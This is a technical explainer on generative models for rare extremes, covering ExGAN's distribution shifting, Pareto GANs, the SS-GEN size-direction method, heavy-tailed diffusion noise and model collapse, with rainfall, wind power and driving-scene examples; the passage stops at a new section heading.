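A generator can fail by returning something close to the most extreme cases in its training data instead of what was requested. Examples include the cyclone forecasts that stalled near 980 hPa and the images in which Sethi and colleagues asked for no circles and got between one and three. If engineers can compute the severity of each map, they can easily detect this failure by plotting requested rainfall against actual rainfall. A curve that flattens above 225 mm shows that the labels no longer control rainfall beyond that point.

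A generator that scales up an ordinary sample is harder to detect. If it multiplies every cell in a map of a 100 mm day by 3.24, the rainfall exactly matches the requested 324 mm. But the rain still covers the same area in the same proportions, whereas a real 324 mm day might come from a different kind of storm. A penalty for missing the requested total can encourage this scaling, because multiplying a familiar pattern is an easy way to reduce the penalty.

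The generator can also copy a few extremes from its training data regardless of the noise, since the copies match both the label and the real data. Sethi and colleagues cite earlier work that links such copying in diffusion models to small training sets, repeated examples, text labels and guidance. The engineers can check for copying by holding the label fixed, changing the noise and comparing the maps with the wettest days in the archive. Tsao and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that StormGen's storms were about as far from their nearest training example as held-out real storms were.

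### Describing a scene instead of a number

A single number can't describe what makes a traffic scene dangerous, so developers of driving software often generate scenes from a description or a layout. Many use a world model, which generates what a vehicle's sensors would record and updates the scene as the vehicle moves. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, introduced one in *The Waymo World Model* (2026), adapting Google DeepMind's general world model, Genie 3, to produce both camera images and lidar (laser measurements of distance).

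Waymo's engineers can control a scene in three ways. They can change how the vehicle drives to test, for example, whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. Or they can describe the time of day, the weather or an entire scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and an elephant in the road. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded.

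Waymo attributes this range to the huge and varied set of videos used to train Genie 3, which cover far more than its own cars have recorded. A request that would require extrapolating from Waymo's driving records may therefore only require interpolating within the videos, much as data on cyclones in one ocean helped with those in another. This argument is weaker for lidar, because Waymo relies on further training to transfer what Genie 3 learned from flat video into lidar, and it probably has few real lidar recordings of tornadoes to check the result against.

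Many of these scenes combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way, such as palm trees and snow. In experiments by Sethi and colleagues, models were more accurate on new combinations when they had seen more of the other combinations in training. Models trained on a quarter of the possible pairings of colour and number drew the right number of objects in 38 percent of images with new pairings, compared with 97 percent for models trained on three quarters of the pairings.

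Waymo's announcement gives no measurements of how often a scene matches its description, how closely the generated lidar agrees with real lidar, or whether the driving software reacts to a generated scene as it would to the same scene in real life. The videos are good evidence that the model can produce striking and varied scenes, but not that a pass or a failure in one of them would be repeated on the road.

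A described scene also has no probability attached. The engineers in the rainfall example could read the probability of 324 mm from a fitted curve, however uncertain, but there is no such curve for "a truck facing the wrong way". Suppose a car running the driving software crashes in 3 percent of generated scenes of this kind. If the car meets such a truck once in 10,000 hours of driving, it would crash this way about once in 333,000 hours. If it meets one only once in a million hours, it would crash this way about once in 33 million hours. Testers have to get the encounter rate from crash reports, fleet records or expert judgement.

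Even if the encounter rate is right, the 3 percent may be wrong. The description doesn't specify how far away the truck is, how fast the car is going or whether it is dark, so the model fills in these details from its training data. People tend to film and share dramatic events, so a model trained on such videos could make the trucks appear closer or more suddenly than they usually do.

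## Shifting the training data toward the tail

A severity label can't make up for an archive with too few severe storms. Another approach is to replace the archive's mild days with extreme maps from a generator before training on it. Bhatia and colleagues call this distribution shifting. Their method, ExGAN, first shifts the archive this way and then trains a conditional GAN on the result. *Beyond the Norm* (Gu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, counts ExGAN among the first methods to build extreme value theory directly into a generator.

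### How the shift works

The user chooses c, the share of the data to keep at each shift, and k, the number of shifts. Bhatia and colleagues used c = 0.75 and k = 10. With their 2,557 training maps, the first shift goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary GAN on the whole archive.
2. Rank the real maps by total rainfall and keep the wettest 75 percent, which is 1,917 maps.
3. Generate about 853 maps with the GAN and add the wettest 640, which brings the set back to 2,557.

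In the second shift, the program trains the GAN on this mixed set. It then keeps the wettest 56 percent (0.75²) of the real archive and fills the remaining 1,119 places with the wettest three quarters of a new batch of generated maps. It discards the maps generated in the first shift.

At each shift, the program discards the driest quarter of the generated maps so that the rest match the real maps it keeps. For example, if the set already follows the distribution of the wettest half of all days, a GAN that copied it perfectly would produce the same distribution. The wettest 75 percent of its output would then represent the wettest 37.5 percent of days, as would the real maps kept at that shift. If this holds at every shift, the set after k shifts represents the wettest cᵏ of days, where c is the fraction kept each time, here 0.75.

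The table shows how the set changes with c = 0.75. The last column gives the share of the shifted set that should be more extreme than a 1-in-10,000 day.

| Shifts | Share of days represented | Real maps | Generated maps | τ = 0.0001 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2,557 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 75% | 1,917 | 640 | 0.00013 |
| 5 | 24% | 606 | 1,951 | 0.00042 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 144 | 2,413 | 0.0018 |
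| 22 | 0.18% | 4 | 2,553 | 0.056 |

After ten shifts, the set represents the wettest 5.6 percent of days, but only about 144 of its maps are real.

### Asking for a severity

The second half of ExGAN fits a GPD to the severities in the shifted set and trains a conditional GAN. Each map in the set has its own total rainfall as its label. For the generated maps, the program draws a severity e from the fitted GPD and gives it to the generator along with the latent noise z. It also adds an extremeness loss to the usual GAN loss,

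L_ext = average of |e − E(G(z, e))| / e,

where G(z, e) is the generated map. If the label is 324 mm and the map has 300 mm, the penalty is 24/324, or about 0.07.

To request a map, the user chooses τ and the program converts it to

τ′ = τ/cᵏ.

The division is needed because every map in the shifted set is already extreme. The wettest 1 percent of all days make up about 18 percent of the shifted set (0.01/0.056 ≈ 0.18). The program finds the severity that a draw from the GPD exceeds with probability τ′ and passes it to the generator with fresh noise. This is the same extrapolation as in the return-level formula, with cᵏ in place of p, the share of days above the threshold.

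Shifting the training data does not eliminate extrapolation. At τ = 0.0001, τ′ is 0.0018, so only four or five of the 2,557 maps in the shifted set should be more extreme than the requested level, and most likely all of them are generated. The expected number of such maps in the original archive is 0.26.

### How far to shift

More shifts would bring the request closer to the middle of the training set. For a 1-in-10,000 day to become a 1-in-20 day, cᵏ would have to be 0.002, which takes about 22 shifts at c = 0.75. That would leave four real daily maps, so the final GAN would train almost entirely on the output of earlier GANs.

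The engineers could reach the same 5.6 percent in one step by setting c to 0.056 and k to 1. They would train one GAN on the whole archive, generate about 43,000 maps and keep the wettest 2,413. This is rejection sampling at a level where the ordinary GAN still worked well, and it would take about half a minute at 1,500 maps per second. No generator in the loop would train on generated maps, though the final conditional GAN still would. But the GAN supplying the extremes would have learned mostly from ordinary days. With ten small steps, each GAN trains on a wetter set than the last, but nine of the ten train partly on generated maps.

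Shifting the data in small steps also takes more training. ExGAN needs ten rounds of training in the loop and then a conditional GAN, while the baseline needs one GAN. The networks are small enough that Bhatia and colleagues tested their code on a single graphics card with 12 GB of memory. Starting each round from the previous round's weights can save time.

ExGAN generates 100 maps in 0.002 seconds, but that figure excludes training. If the extra training took ten hours, the baseline could produce about 476,000 maps at τ = 0.01 in the same time, which is more than most stress tests need. At τ = 0.001, the baseline produced no maps in an hour, so ExGAN's potential advantage there is that it can produce such maps at all.

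### What the experiments found

Bhatia and colleagues trained ExGAN on US rainfall from 2010 to 2016 and tested it on extreme days from 2017 to 2020. Its maps had an FID of 0.0236, compared with 0.0406 for extreme maps from the ordinary GAN, so as a group they were closer to real extreme days.

A second measure, reconstruction loss, tests whether the generator can produce storms it has not trained on. For each held-out map, the program searches for the latent noise that brings the generator's output closest to the map, then records the remaining squared error. The average was 0.0172 for ExGAN, 41 percent lower than the ordinary GAN's 0.0292. A generator that could make only a few kinds of storm would do badly on this test. But the test doesn't measure how often the generator makes each kind, because the error for a storm can be low even if the noise that produces it is almost never drawn.

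The generated maps also matched their labels well, with an average error of 3.14 percent in total rainfall.

An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, suggests that the shift accounts for the gain in realism. The conditional GAN trained without shifting had an FID of 0.0493, more than twice ExGAN's.

A plausible reason is that the GAN trains on severe storms more often. In the original archive, most batches of 256 maps contain no 1-in-1,000 day. In the shifted set, such days should make up about one map in 56, so an average batch has four or five. The discriminator therefore trains regularly on telling real severe storms from generated ones, and its feedback helps the generator improve them. The set also stays at its full size, which matters because a GAN trained on the 144 real maps alone could easily memorise them.

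The refill can't add information about the weather, however, because every generated map comes from the archive, the network's structure and random noise. The shift can carry patterns over from fairly wet days to very wet ones, which helps if the two are alike. If the worst floods come from a kind of storm that the archive lacks, repeating the shift won't generate that kind of storm.

A useful control would repeat each of the 144 real maps about 18 times. This would give the same balance of severities without generated data, so comparing it with ExGAN would show how much the generated maps contribute.

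### What the experiments could not test

The held-out maps show days above the 95th percentile of total rainfall. Four years have 1,461 days, so there would be roughly 70 such maps, most of them only moderately extreme. About one or two would be 1-in-1,000 days, and the expected number of 1-in-10,000 days is about 0.15. The FID therefore provides some evidence about realism near the 1-in-20 level but almost none at 1 in 10,000, the rarest level at which ExGAN was timed.

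The severity of the rarest maps is also doubtful. Like the baseline, ExGAN ends in a tanh layer, which caps the rainfall in each cell. If extremeness were measured by peak rainfall, the shift would therefore stop at that cap.

This matters in practice because of the fitted curve in the published code. If that curve set the requested severities, and the scaling is as assumed earlier, neither ExGAN nor the baseline could have produced the severity requested at τ = 0.0001. ExGAN would still have generated its maps just as quickly, but they couldn't have been as severe as their labels. An average error of 3.14 percent doesn't rule this out, because most requests drawn from the curve are far milder.

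ExGAN also has no proof that its samples approach the true distribution of extreme days. *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026), which cites ExGAN, gives formal guarantees for its own method and describes earlier generative approaches to extremes as lacking them. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* explains that regions without data provide no information, so any guarantee there depends on extra assumptions. ExGAN uses the GPD as such an assumption about total rainfall but has no equivalent for where the rain falls.

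### Which measures it allows

The data-shifting half of ExGAN uses the extremeness measure E only to rank maps, so E can be any measure that a program can compute. The other half, the extremeness loss, also needs E to be differentiable.

The city's engineers could therefore shift the archive by the water level at the levee and then train an ordinary conditional GAN without the extremeness loss. This would be slow, because the program generates about 24,400 candidate maps over ten shifts, and ranking them with a water model that takes ten minutes per map would take about 170 days on one machine. A neural network trained to imitate the water model would solve both problems because it is fast and differentiable. But the program would then select maps by the network's estimate of the water level, so errors in that estimate would affect which maps it selects.

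### How errors build up

Each GAN in the loop after the first trains partly on its predecessor's output. Its discriminator receives the generated maps in the shifted set as real examples, so it cannot correct their faults. The most obvious risk is that these faults grow from one GAN to the next.

Selection makes this worse when a fault increases the total rainfall. Suppose 1 percent of each GAN's maps have a false haze of drizzle over the whole country. The haze makes these maps so wet that they always pass the cut, and their share of the kept maps rises from 1 percent to 1.33 percent. The next GAN copies the hazy maps it was trained on and adds a new 1 percent of its own. After ten shifts, hazy maps would make up about 17 percent of the set, even allowing for the real maps in it. The final discriminator would learn that about one extreme day in six has this haze, which real storms don't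 have.

Rare kinds of storm can disappear in the same gradual way. Suppose hurricanes make up 10 percent of real days at every severity, and each GAN produces them at 90 percent of the rate in its training set. That shortfall would be hard to notice in a single GAN, but after ten shifts hurricanes would make up only about 6 percent of the set. Without the real maps, the share would be about 3.5 percent. The real maps slow the decline least in the last few shifts, when few of them remain.

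Errors in severity affect the probabilities because the formula τ′ = τ/cᵏ assumes that each shift is exactly as large as intended. If the generated maps were slightly too mild, so that each shift kept the equivalent of the wettest 80 percent instead of 75, ten shifts would give a set representing the wettest 10.7 percent of days, not 5.6. A request for a 1-in-10,000 day would then return something closer to a 1-in-5,000 day. Again, the real maps would reduce the error somewhat.

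These examples show how small faults could build up unnoticed, but none of them measures ExGAN. The FID results suggest that at the 1-in-20 level, any damage from such faults was smaller than the benefit of the shift.

### Evidence from training on generated data

Researchers have studied loops like this mainly because AI-generated text and images now end up in the training data of later models. They call the resulting decline "model collapse". *Context Collapse* (2026) describes early collapse, in which a model loses the tail of the distribution, and late collapse, in which its output narrows to a small range.

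Shifting changes which days are in the tail of the training set. After ten shifts, a 1-in-20 day is ordinary, and early collapse would mostly affect the 1-in-1,000 days and the unusual types of storm. The engineers have the fewest real maps to check against for those days.

The severity of the problem depends on how much real data remains in the training set. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, and even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This probably matters less here than it seems to, because the engineers have 144 relevant maps and no prospect of many more. They need to know whether the generated maps are better than nothing.

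*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du et al., 2026) studies a case closer to ExGAN, because its loop also selects which generated samples to keep. The paper starts from a simple model used in earlier work, in which a program fits a bell curve to some data, draws new samples from the curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. If each batch replaces the one before, the variance eventually shrinks to zero. If the program instead keeps the original data and every later batch, the variance stabilizes. With 200 samples per round, the paper's formula implies that it stabilizes at about 99 percent of its original value on average.

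Qiao and colleagues then have the program select only the samples closest to a chosen target. They prove that with this selection, the variance shrinks to zero even if the program keeps all the earlier data. In their simulations, most of the variance disappeared early and the rest declined slowly, so stopping after ten rounds may not avoid the loss.

Their proof doesn't apply directly to ExGAN, because ExGAN keeps every map above a cut instead of those near one target. If excesses in severity over a threshold follow a GPD, those over any higher threshold do too, with the same tail index ξ, and their spread doesn't shrink unless ξ is negative. With ξ = 0 and a scale of 20 mm, the excesses average 20 mm however many times the program raises the cut. A perfect generator could therefore keep shifting without losing variety in severity. A generator whose tail is too thin would produce smaller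 excesses with each higher cut, and a generator with a ceiling would produce storms with severities clustered beneath it.

Nothing comparable protects the variety of rainfall patterns. Selection by total rainfall favours whichever pattern the generator can most easily make very wet. Qiao and colleagues also find that selection does the most harm when the real data used to judge the samples are few and unrepresentative, which fairly describes a few extreme days from one archive.

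Diffusion models have this problem too. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) finds that when these models are trained repeatedly on their own output, they go from generating new images to reproducing their training data. In later shifts, a storm generator could produce mostly near-copies of the same few real storms.

Selecting the training data may also help. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, filter out the less realistic synthetic samples before each round of training. This reduced collapse on several real datasets and consistently outperformed existing remedies, without increasing the compute needed for training. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* likewise reports that choosing the training subset carefully reduces the decline.

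ExGAN's filter selects for severity, which can let faults through, whereas the filter that Cai and colleagues use selects for realism. The engineers could apply both, discarding unrealistic maps before ranking the rest by rainfall. This would probably remove obvious faults like the false haze, but it could also remove good maps of unprecedented storms, because a filter trained on the archive may score anything unfamiliar as unrealistic.

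### Later uses

In the most informative outside test, *Extreme Grid Operation Scenario Generation Framework*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) split two years of output from 11 wind farms in northern China into 600 days for training and 130 for testing. They kept c at 0.75 and k at 10. They labelled each day with its maximum, minimum and average power and its volatility, so that a planner could request, for instance, a day on which a typhoon forces the turbines to shut down.

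The experiment compared a conditional GAN, the same GAN with distribution shifting, and a full model with both shifting and the extremeness loss. The first results column gives the squared error between real extreme days and days generated from the same labels, and the second gives the error in matching the labels.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Label error |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 0.0375 | 0.0320 |
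| With distribution shifting | 0.0266 | 0.0159 |
| With shifting and extremeness loss | 0.0236 | 0.0132 |

Shifting cut the reconstruction error by 29 percent and halved the label error. The extremeness loss then reduced these errors by a further 11 and 17 percent. As in the rainfall ablation, most of the benefit came from the shift, even though the data are very different. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from one region and 130 test days can include only a few truly rare ones. The wind study also left out the correlation between sites, which matters to a grid operator because lost output is much harder to replace when all the farms stop at once than when they stop one at a time.

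Liu and colleagues also changed the loop. ExGAN goes back to the real archive at each shift, while their version keeps the top 75 percent of the current mixed set, including generated days. If the generator is accurate, about as many real days remain as in ExGAN. If it exaggerates, generated days displace real ones and can stay in the set for several rounds. ExGAN's version looks safer because it always keeps the real extremes.

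*GANs for Realistic and Extreme Events*, a student project by Antony, Gklantzounis and Vossos with advisers from the European Investment Bank, applied ExGAN's shifting and conditional generation to financial losses from natural disasters. Many countries had fewer than 20 recorded losses, too few to train a GAN, so the team pooled countries by climate zone, generated extreme losses for each zone, and converted them back to country level. Two of the four GAN designs failed to reproduce the original distribution of losses even before any shifting. The team left tuning for later, so the project is better evidence of how the method might fit into a risk model than of how well it works.

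Gu and colleagues tried to extend the method with GPGAN, which replaces ExGAN's single severity value with a GPD in several dimensions and adjusts the boundary of the extreme region for each sample. This would suit a city with two rivers, where one number can't describe which of them floods. Bhatia's doctoral thesis, *Streaming Anomaly Detection* (2022), restates the original rainfall results.

Pooling may be the most useful idea in this later work for the city's engineers, because it adds real storms. If they could combine their archive with those of nine cities that have similar storms, the wettest 5.6 percent would contain about 1,440 real maps instead of 144. Those maps would fill more than half of a 2,557-map training set at the stage where 94 percent of ExGAN's set was generated. Neighbouring cities often record the same storm, so the maps would show fewer than 1,440 separate storms,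 and the engineers would have to check that a storm from another city could happen in theirs.

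## Building the shape of the tail into the generator

A finite network fed with Gaussian noise can't produce a heavy tail, however many storms are in its training data. Engineers who believe that rainfall has a heavy tail can build this into the generator by feeding it heavy-tailed noise, by training it only on storm patterns and taking storm size from a formula, or by stretching the extremes of an already trained model. Each method uses an estimated tail index ξ to extrapolate beyond the record, so errors in ξ carry over to the scenarios.

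### A GAN with heavy-tailed noise

Huster and colleagues built their Pareto GAN by replacing the usual bell-curve noise with draws from a GPD. For each noise input, the program draws a number U evenly between 0 and 1 and computes

Z = (U^(−ξ) − 1)/ξ.

With ξ = 0.5, one draw in 100 exceeds 18 and one in 10,000 exceeds 198. For a standard bell curve, those levels are only 2.3 and 3.7. The Pareto GAN's noise is already spread out, so its network doesn't need the steep slopes that an ordinary GAN's network needs.

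Huster and colleagues prove that if a piecewise-linear generator takes this noise and its output has no upper limit, the output has the same tail index as the noise. The argument resembles the one for Gaussian noise. On the network's last straight piece the output is wz + b, so for a large enough x,

P(output > x) = P(Z > (x − b)/w) = (1 + ξ(x − b)/w)^(−1/ξ).

Large values therefore become rare at the rate x^(−1/ξ), whatever w and b are.

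Training therefore can't correct a wrong ξ, which Huster and colleagues estimate from the data beforehand. With only seven years of rainfall data, that estimate is very uncertain, and a Pareto GAN's output would have whatever tail the estimate implied.

Scenarios often combine variables with different tails. Huster and colleagues therefore use noise with ξ = 1 and raise each output to its own power β, keeping its sign, which multiplies the output's tail index by β. With β = 0.5, an output of 10,000 becomes 100, and the variable's tail index becomes 0.5.

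Huster and colleagues also base the loss function on a root of the distance, the version that did much better in their experiment with 1,000 variables. They replace the ordinary distance d with d^(1/γ), which has a finite average as long as γ is greater than ξ. With γ = 2, a distance of 10,000 counts as 100. The training signal for an outlier is then only 10 times weaker at a distance of 1,000 than at 10, a much gentler decline than under a capped distance. They also looked at some of the variables that the Pareto GAN had generated with the ordinary distance and found that many had a limit on one side. The theorem allows this, since it covers only outputs without a limit.

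On single variables, the Pareto GAN had the smallest tail error for the times between keystrokes, daily views of Wikipedia articles, and daily changes in the share prices of S&P 500 companies. Its error was 21.1 for the keystroke times and 4.5 for the Wikipedia views, about half that of the best alternative in each case. Huster and colleagues trained on less than a tenth of each dataset and tested on most of the rest, so the test included values more extreme than any in training. Unlike the other GANs, the Pareto GAN also kept its accuracy in narrow networks.

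A rainfall map is harder because the theorem covers one output at a time and doesn't determine which cells become extreme together. Suppose the generator has 200 independent heavy-tailed noise inputs. A very extreme map then almost always comes from one enormous input while the other 199 are ordinary. Once that input is large enough, the network's output changes linearly with it, so the map is roughly a fixed pattern multiplied by the input's size. The most extreme maps would therefore show at most about 200 patterns, however varied real storms are. This limit follows from the design, but Huster and colleagues didn't measure it, and it may matter only at severities far beyond those a test needs.

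In their review of earlier work, Cherkaoui and colleagues describe other GANs that build in the tail by changing what the network represents, the data, or the loss. EV-GAN learns a smooth, bounded function related to the tail index instead of the extreme values themselves, which have no limit. evtGAN fits an extreme-value distribution to each variable, puts the variables on a common scale, trains a GAN on how they depend on one another, and converts the output back. TailGAN, one of the models in the checkpoint-pooling experiments, uses a loss that penalises errors in a portfolio's Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall.

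### Splitting size from direction

A generator can avoid the problem of heavy tails if it only has to learn what an extreme looks like, not how large it is. The size of a scenario can be the sum of its values, and its direction is those values divided by the size. If two rivers rise 3 metres and 1 metre above normal, the size is 4 and the direction is (0.75, 0.25). For a rainfall map, the size is the total rainfall and the direction is each cell's share of it. *Clustering extremal dependence structures via Wasserstein distances between angular measures* (2026) explains that, once the variables are on a common scale, a direction near a corner such as (1, 0) means only one variable is extreme, and a direction near the centre means they are all extreme together.

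In many heavy-tailed systems, size and direction become independent once the size is large enough. Suppose a bank's losses on ten loan portfolios depend on one economic shock plus smaller influences on each portfolio. In a mild downturn, the smaller influences vary the mix of losses, but in a severe one the shock outweighs them. Doubling a severe shock then roughly doubles every loss, which changes the total (the size) but leaves the proportions (the direction) about the same.

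The same can hold when there are several kinds of shock. Suppose the chance of a loss above r is 3/r² from a housing crash and 1/r² from an oil crisis. Three quarters of the losses above r come from housing, however large r is. With lighter tails, the share changes as r grows. If the chances were 3 exp(−r/20) and exp(−r/25), housing would account for 52 percent of losses above 100 but only 13 percent of those above 300.

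For heavy tails, the general form of this result is

P(size > r and direction in A, given size > t) ≈ (t/r)^s × P(direction in A, given size > t),

where t is a high threshold, A is any set of directions, and s = 1/ξ. Statisticians call this multivariate regular variation. If the variables have different tails, analysts usually convert them first to a scale on which the value that one day in 100 exceeds becomes 100, and the value that one day in 1,000 exceeds becomes 1,000. *Geometric modelling of spatial extremes* (2025) notes that the size is a single number however many variables there are, so in high dimensions accuracy depends mainly on modelling the directions well.

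### SS-GEN

Gupta and Deo turn this split into a method called SS-GEN (Self-Similar Generative Estimation) in *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, from July 2026. For heavy-tailed data it works as follows:

1. Calculate the size of every record and keep the records above an intermediate threshold t.
2. Divide each of these records by its size, and train an ordinary generator on the resulting directions.
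3. Draw a new direction from the generator, and draw a size from a Pareto law, under which the chance of exceeding r is (t/r)^s.
4. Multiply the direction by the size.

The generator produces only directions, which are bounded, so the theorems about heavy tails don't limit it. Gupta and Deo's GAN ends in a tanh layer, like the one that caps the rainfall in ExGAN's maps, but this layer doesn't cap the size of its samples because the size comes from the Pareto law.

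Suppose an analyst has 10,000 records and sets t at the level that 1 percent of them exceed. The expected number of 1-in-a-million events among them is 0.01, so a generator has no examples to learn from. But the 100 records above t give SS-GEN 100 directions to learn from, and if the split holds at t, those directions also apply to the 1-in-a-million event. With s = 2.5, the size of that event is t × (0.01/0.000001)^(1/2.5), or about 40t. The analyst can start the Pareto law at 40t and generate such events directly, without discarding milder ones.

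The size is much less certain than this suggests. Gupta and Deo estimate s with Hill's estimator, whose standard error with 100 records is about 10 percent. If the estimate were 2.25, the 1-in-a-million size would be about 60t, and if it were 2.75, about 28t. 100 examples are also few for a generator that has to learn complicated patterns.

Gupta and Deo prove that, for heavy-tailed data, the relative error in the probability of an extreme event shrinks to zero as the event becomes rarer, provided that the threshold t also rises, but more slowly. The proof assumes that the method has the right directions above t and that every scenario in the event is larger than t. If a moderate storm on saturated ground can top the levee, some dangerous scenarios lie below t, and SS-GEN's generator never produces them.

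For lighter tails, where the mix of directions keeps changing with size, Gupta and Deo propose a version that draws the size from a distribution that depends on the direction. Its guarantee is weaker because it applies to the logarithm of the probability. A 10 percent error in the logarithm could turn a true probability of one in a million into an estimate of four in a million. They leave experiments with this version for later.

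### How well SS-GEN worked

In their experiments, Gupta and Deo drew 1,000 records from an artificial distribution of ten variables, an equal mix of two heavy-tailed distributions with slightly different tail indices. They set t at the 90th percentile, which left 100 directions for training the GAN. They then estimated the risk of a portfolio that depended on all ten variables. The table shows the results over 1,000 repetitions.

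| How often losses exceed the Value-at-Risk | True Value-at-Risk | Median estimate | Range of 95% of estimates | Error in median Expected Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 20 | 2.48 | 2.55 | 2.33 to 2.82 | 3.2% |
| 1 case in 100 | 5.11 | 5.08 | 4.35 to 5.83 | 5.7% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 11.92 | 13.03 | 9.11 to 18.09 | 17.1% |

The estimates are good at 1 in 100 and rough at 1 in 1,000, where a single estimate could easily be 50 percent too high. The true uncertainty is larger, because Gupta and Deo trained the GAN only once and repeated just the later steps. The experiment also stops at about the level that one of the 1,000 records should exceed, so it doesn't test events far beyond the archive, for which SS-GEN is most attractive.

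A second experiment tested whether SS-GEN reproduces what happens to one portfolio when another, partly overlapping one does badly. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. When the first portfolio was in its worst 1 percent of cases, the distance from the true distribution was 0.058 for SS-GEN, 0.151 for a standard heavy-tailed distribution fitted to all the records, and 0.270 for the roughly ten records that met the condition. With only 500 records to start from, the gap narrowed, with distances of 0.115 for SS-GEN and 0.138 for the fitted distribution. Gupta and Deo did not test other generators designed for extremes, so these results don't show whether SS-GEN is better than a Pareto GAN.

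The more variables there are, the more example directions the generator needs to learn from. In preliminary tests with 20 variables, lowering the threshold from the 90th to the 80th percentile, which doubles the number of examples, reduced the error in the 1-in-20 Value-at-Risk from 11.8 to 1.2 percent and the error in Expected Shortfall from 23.3 to 6.7 percent. A rainfall map has 4,096 cells, about 200 times as many variables. The problem is less than 200 times harder because neighbouring cells tend to be similar, but 100 storms would still be a very small training set.

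Gupta and Deo say that SS-GEN may fail when the cause of extremes changes with severity, when different parts of a mixture dominate at different levels, or when the rate at which extremes thin out oscillates in some directions. The city with thunderstorms and hurricanes could easily have the first two problems. Suppose thunderstorms cause nine in ten days above t, but hurricanes cause nearly all of the 1-in-a-million days. SS-GEN would still generate nine thunderstorms for every hurricane at every severity, and some of those thunderstorms would be larger than any that could occur.

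Engineers can look for this by raising the threshold and checking whether the estimated tail index and the mix of directions stay about the same, although they can't rule out a change beyond the largest events in the archive. If the mix is still changing near the threshold, they can let direction depend on size there. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* describes a method that trains one network to generate sizes and another to generate directions for a given size, and makes direction independent of size only when the size is large.

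### Heavy-tailed noise in diffusion models

A diffusion model trains on data mixed with noise and generates samples by starting from noise, so both stages can use heavy-tailed noise. *Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails. The paper reports that ordinary diffusion models failed to capture heavy tails even with careful data scaling and noise schedules, and that its own models, including t-EDM, did better.

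*Adapting Noise to Data* (2025) compares versions of a rainfall generator that differ only in their noise. One version learns its noise distribution from the data, which avoids choosing a Student-t tail by hand for every variable. The table gives the errors for values above the 99.9th percentile.

| Noise | Error in how often they occur | Error in their average size |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 96.9% | 24.6% |
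| Student-t | 88.6% | 14.8% |
| Learned from the data | 75.5% | 6.3% |

The learned noise clearly helped, especially with the size of extremes, but all three models still had large errors in frequency. If they produced too few extremes, as such models usually do, the Gaussian model produced about 3 percent as many as it should have and the best model about 25 percent.

Heavy-tailed noise is less likely to help when the data's tail is only moderately heavy. *Diffusion Models with Heavy-Tailed Targets* (Yu and Yu, 2026) studies how quickly ordinary Gaussian diffusion improves as the number of records grows. If the tail falls exponentially, even quite slowly, the rate is almost the same as for light-tailed data. If the tail follows a power law, learning is slower, and the rate depends on how heavy the tail is. The results measure error by total variation, the largest difference between the model's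 probability for any event and the true probability. A model that never produced a 1-in-1,000 storm could have a total variation error of only 0.001, so a good rate doesn't guarantee an accurate tail.

### Why heavier noise can make training harder

Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello argue in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (May 2026) that harder training can cancel the benefit of heavy-tailed noise. They divide a diffusion model's error into two parts. The initialization error arises because sampling starts from pure noise, but the noisiest training data still contain a trace of the original data. The training error arises because the network removes noise imperfectly.

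They compare a Gaussian model with DLPM, which uses α-stable noise, a heavy-tailed family that includes the Cauchy distribution. As the length of the noising process, T, increases, their bound on the initialization error shrinks like 1/√T for the Gaussian model and much faster, like exp(−cT), for DLPM. But DLPM's bound on the training error grows in proportion to T, which for DLPM is also the number of denoising steps. For example, if each of 128 steps introduced errors into 0.1 percent of samples and no later step corrected them, 12 percent would be wrong by the end.

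The theory doesn't prove that DLPM is worse. Cherkaoui and colleagues point out that their bounds don't rank the actual errors. They also note that the Gaussian bound leaves out the error from using a finite number of steps, because it treats the process as continuous. They attribute DLPM's better start to its noise schedule, not to its heavy tails.

The stronger evidence comes from their benchmark, which included artificial heavy-tailed data with 150 variables, hourly rainfall at 150 US cities and wildfire sizes. For DLPM and t-EDM, they ran a control with every network weight set to zero, which shows what the noise and the sampling procedure produce without any learning. On the artificial data, t-EDM had almost the same tail as its control. It could produce large values at a reasonable rate without having learned which variables tend to be large together.

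On wildfire sizes, which are single numbers, both heavy-tailed models clearly improved on their controls after training on the same number of records, 25,000. This suggests that the problem in 150 dimensions was at least partly a lack of data. In another experiment, with up to 1,000 training samples, DDPM, an ordinary diffusion model, had a better overall fit than DLPM in 5, 30 and 50 dimensions. With 10,000 samples, DLPM fitted better in 5 and 30 dimensions, but DDPM still fitted better in 50.

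Cherkaoui and colleagues also tested whether heavy-tailed noise helps with rare categories. They trained small models on images from 100 classes, the largest with ten times as many images as the smallest, and used a classifier to find images of the 20 rarest classes. It found 71 among the real images, compared with about 40 from DDPM (56.3 percent of the real count), 8 from DLPM (11.3 percent) and 4 from t-EDM (5.6 percent). These counts are small, and rare classes aren't extreme values, but the result is evidence against using heavy-tailed noise as a general remedy for missing rare cases.

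The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the heavy-tailed models. Cherkaoui and colleagues tuned both the learning rate and the noise scale for DDPM, but only the learning rate for DLPM and t-EDM, and in the main benchmark they trained each final model once. Better tuning might explain part of the difference from *Adapting Noise to Data*, where learned noise did best. Both studies suggest that choosing a heavy-tailed distribution in advance isn't enough, and that the model also needs sufficient data to learn what its extremes should look like.

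### Repairing a trained model

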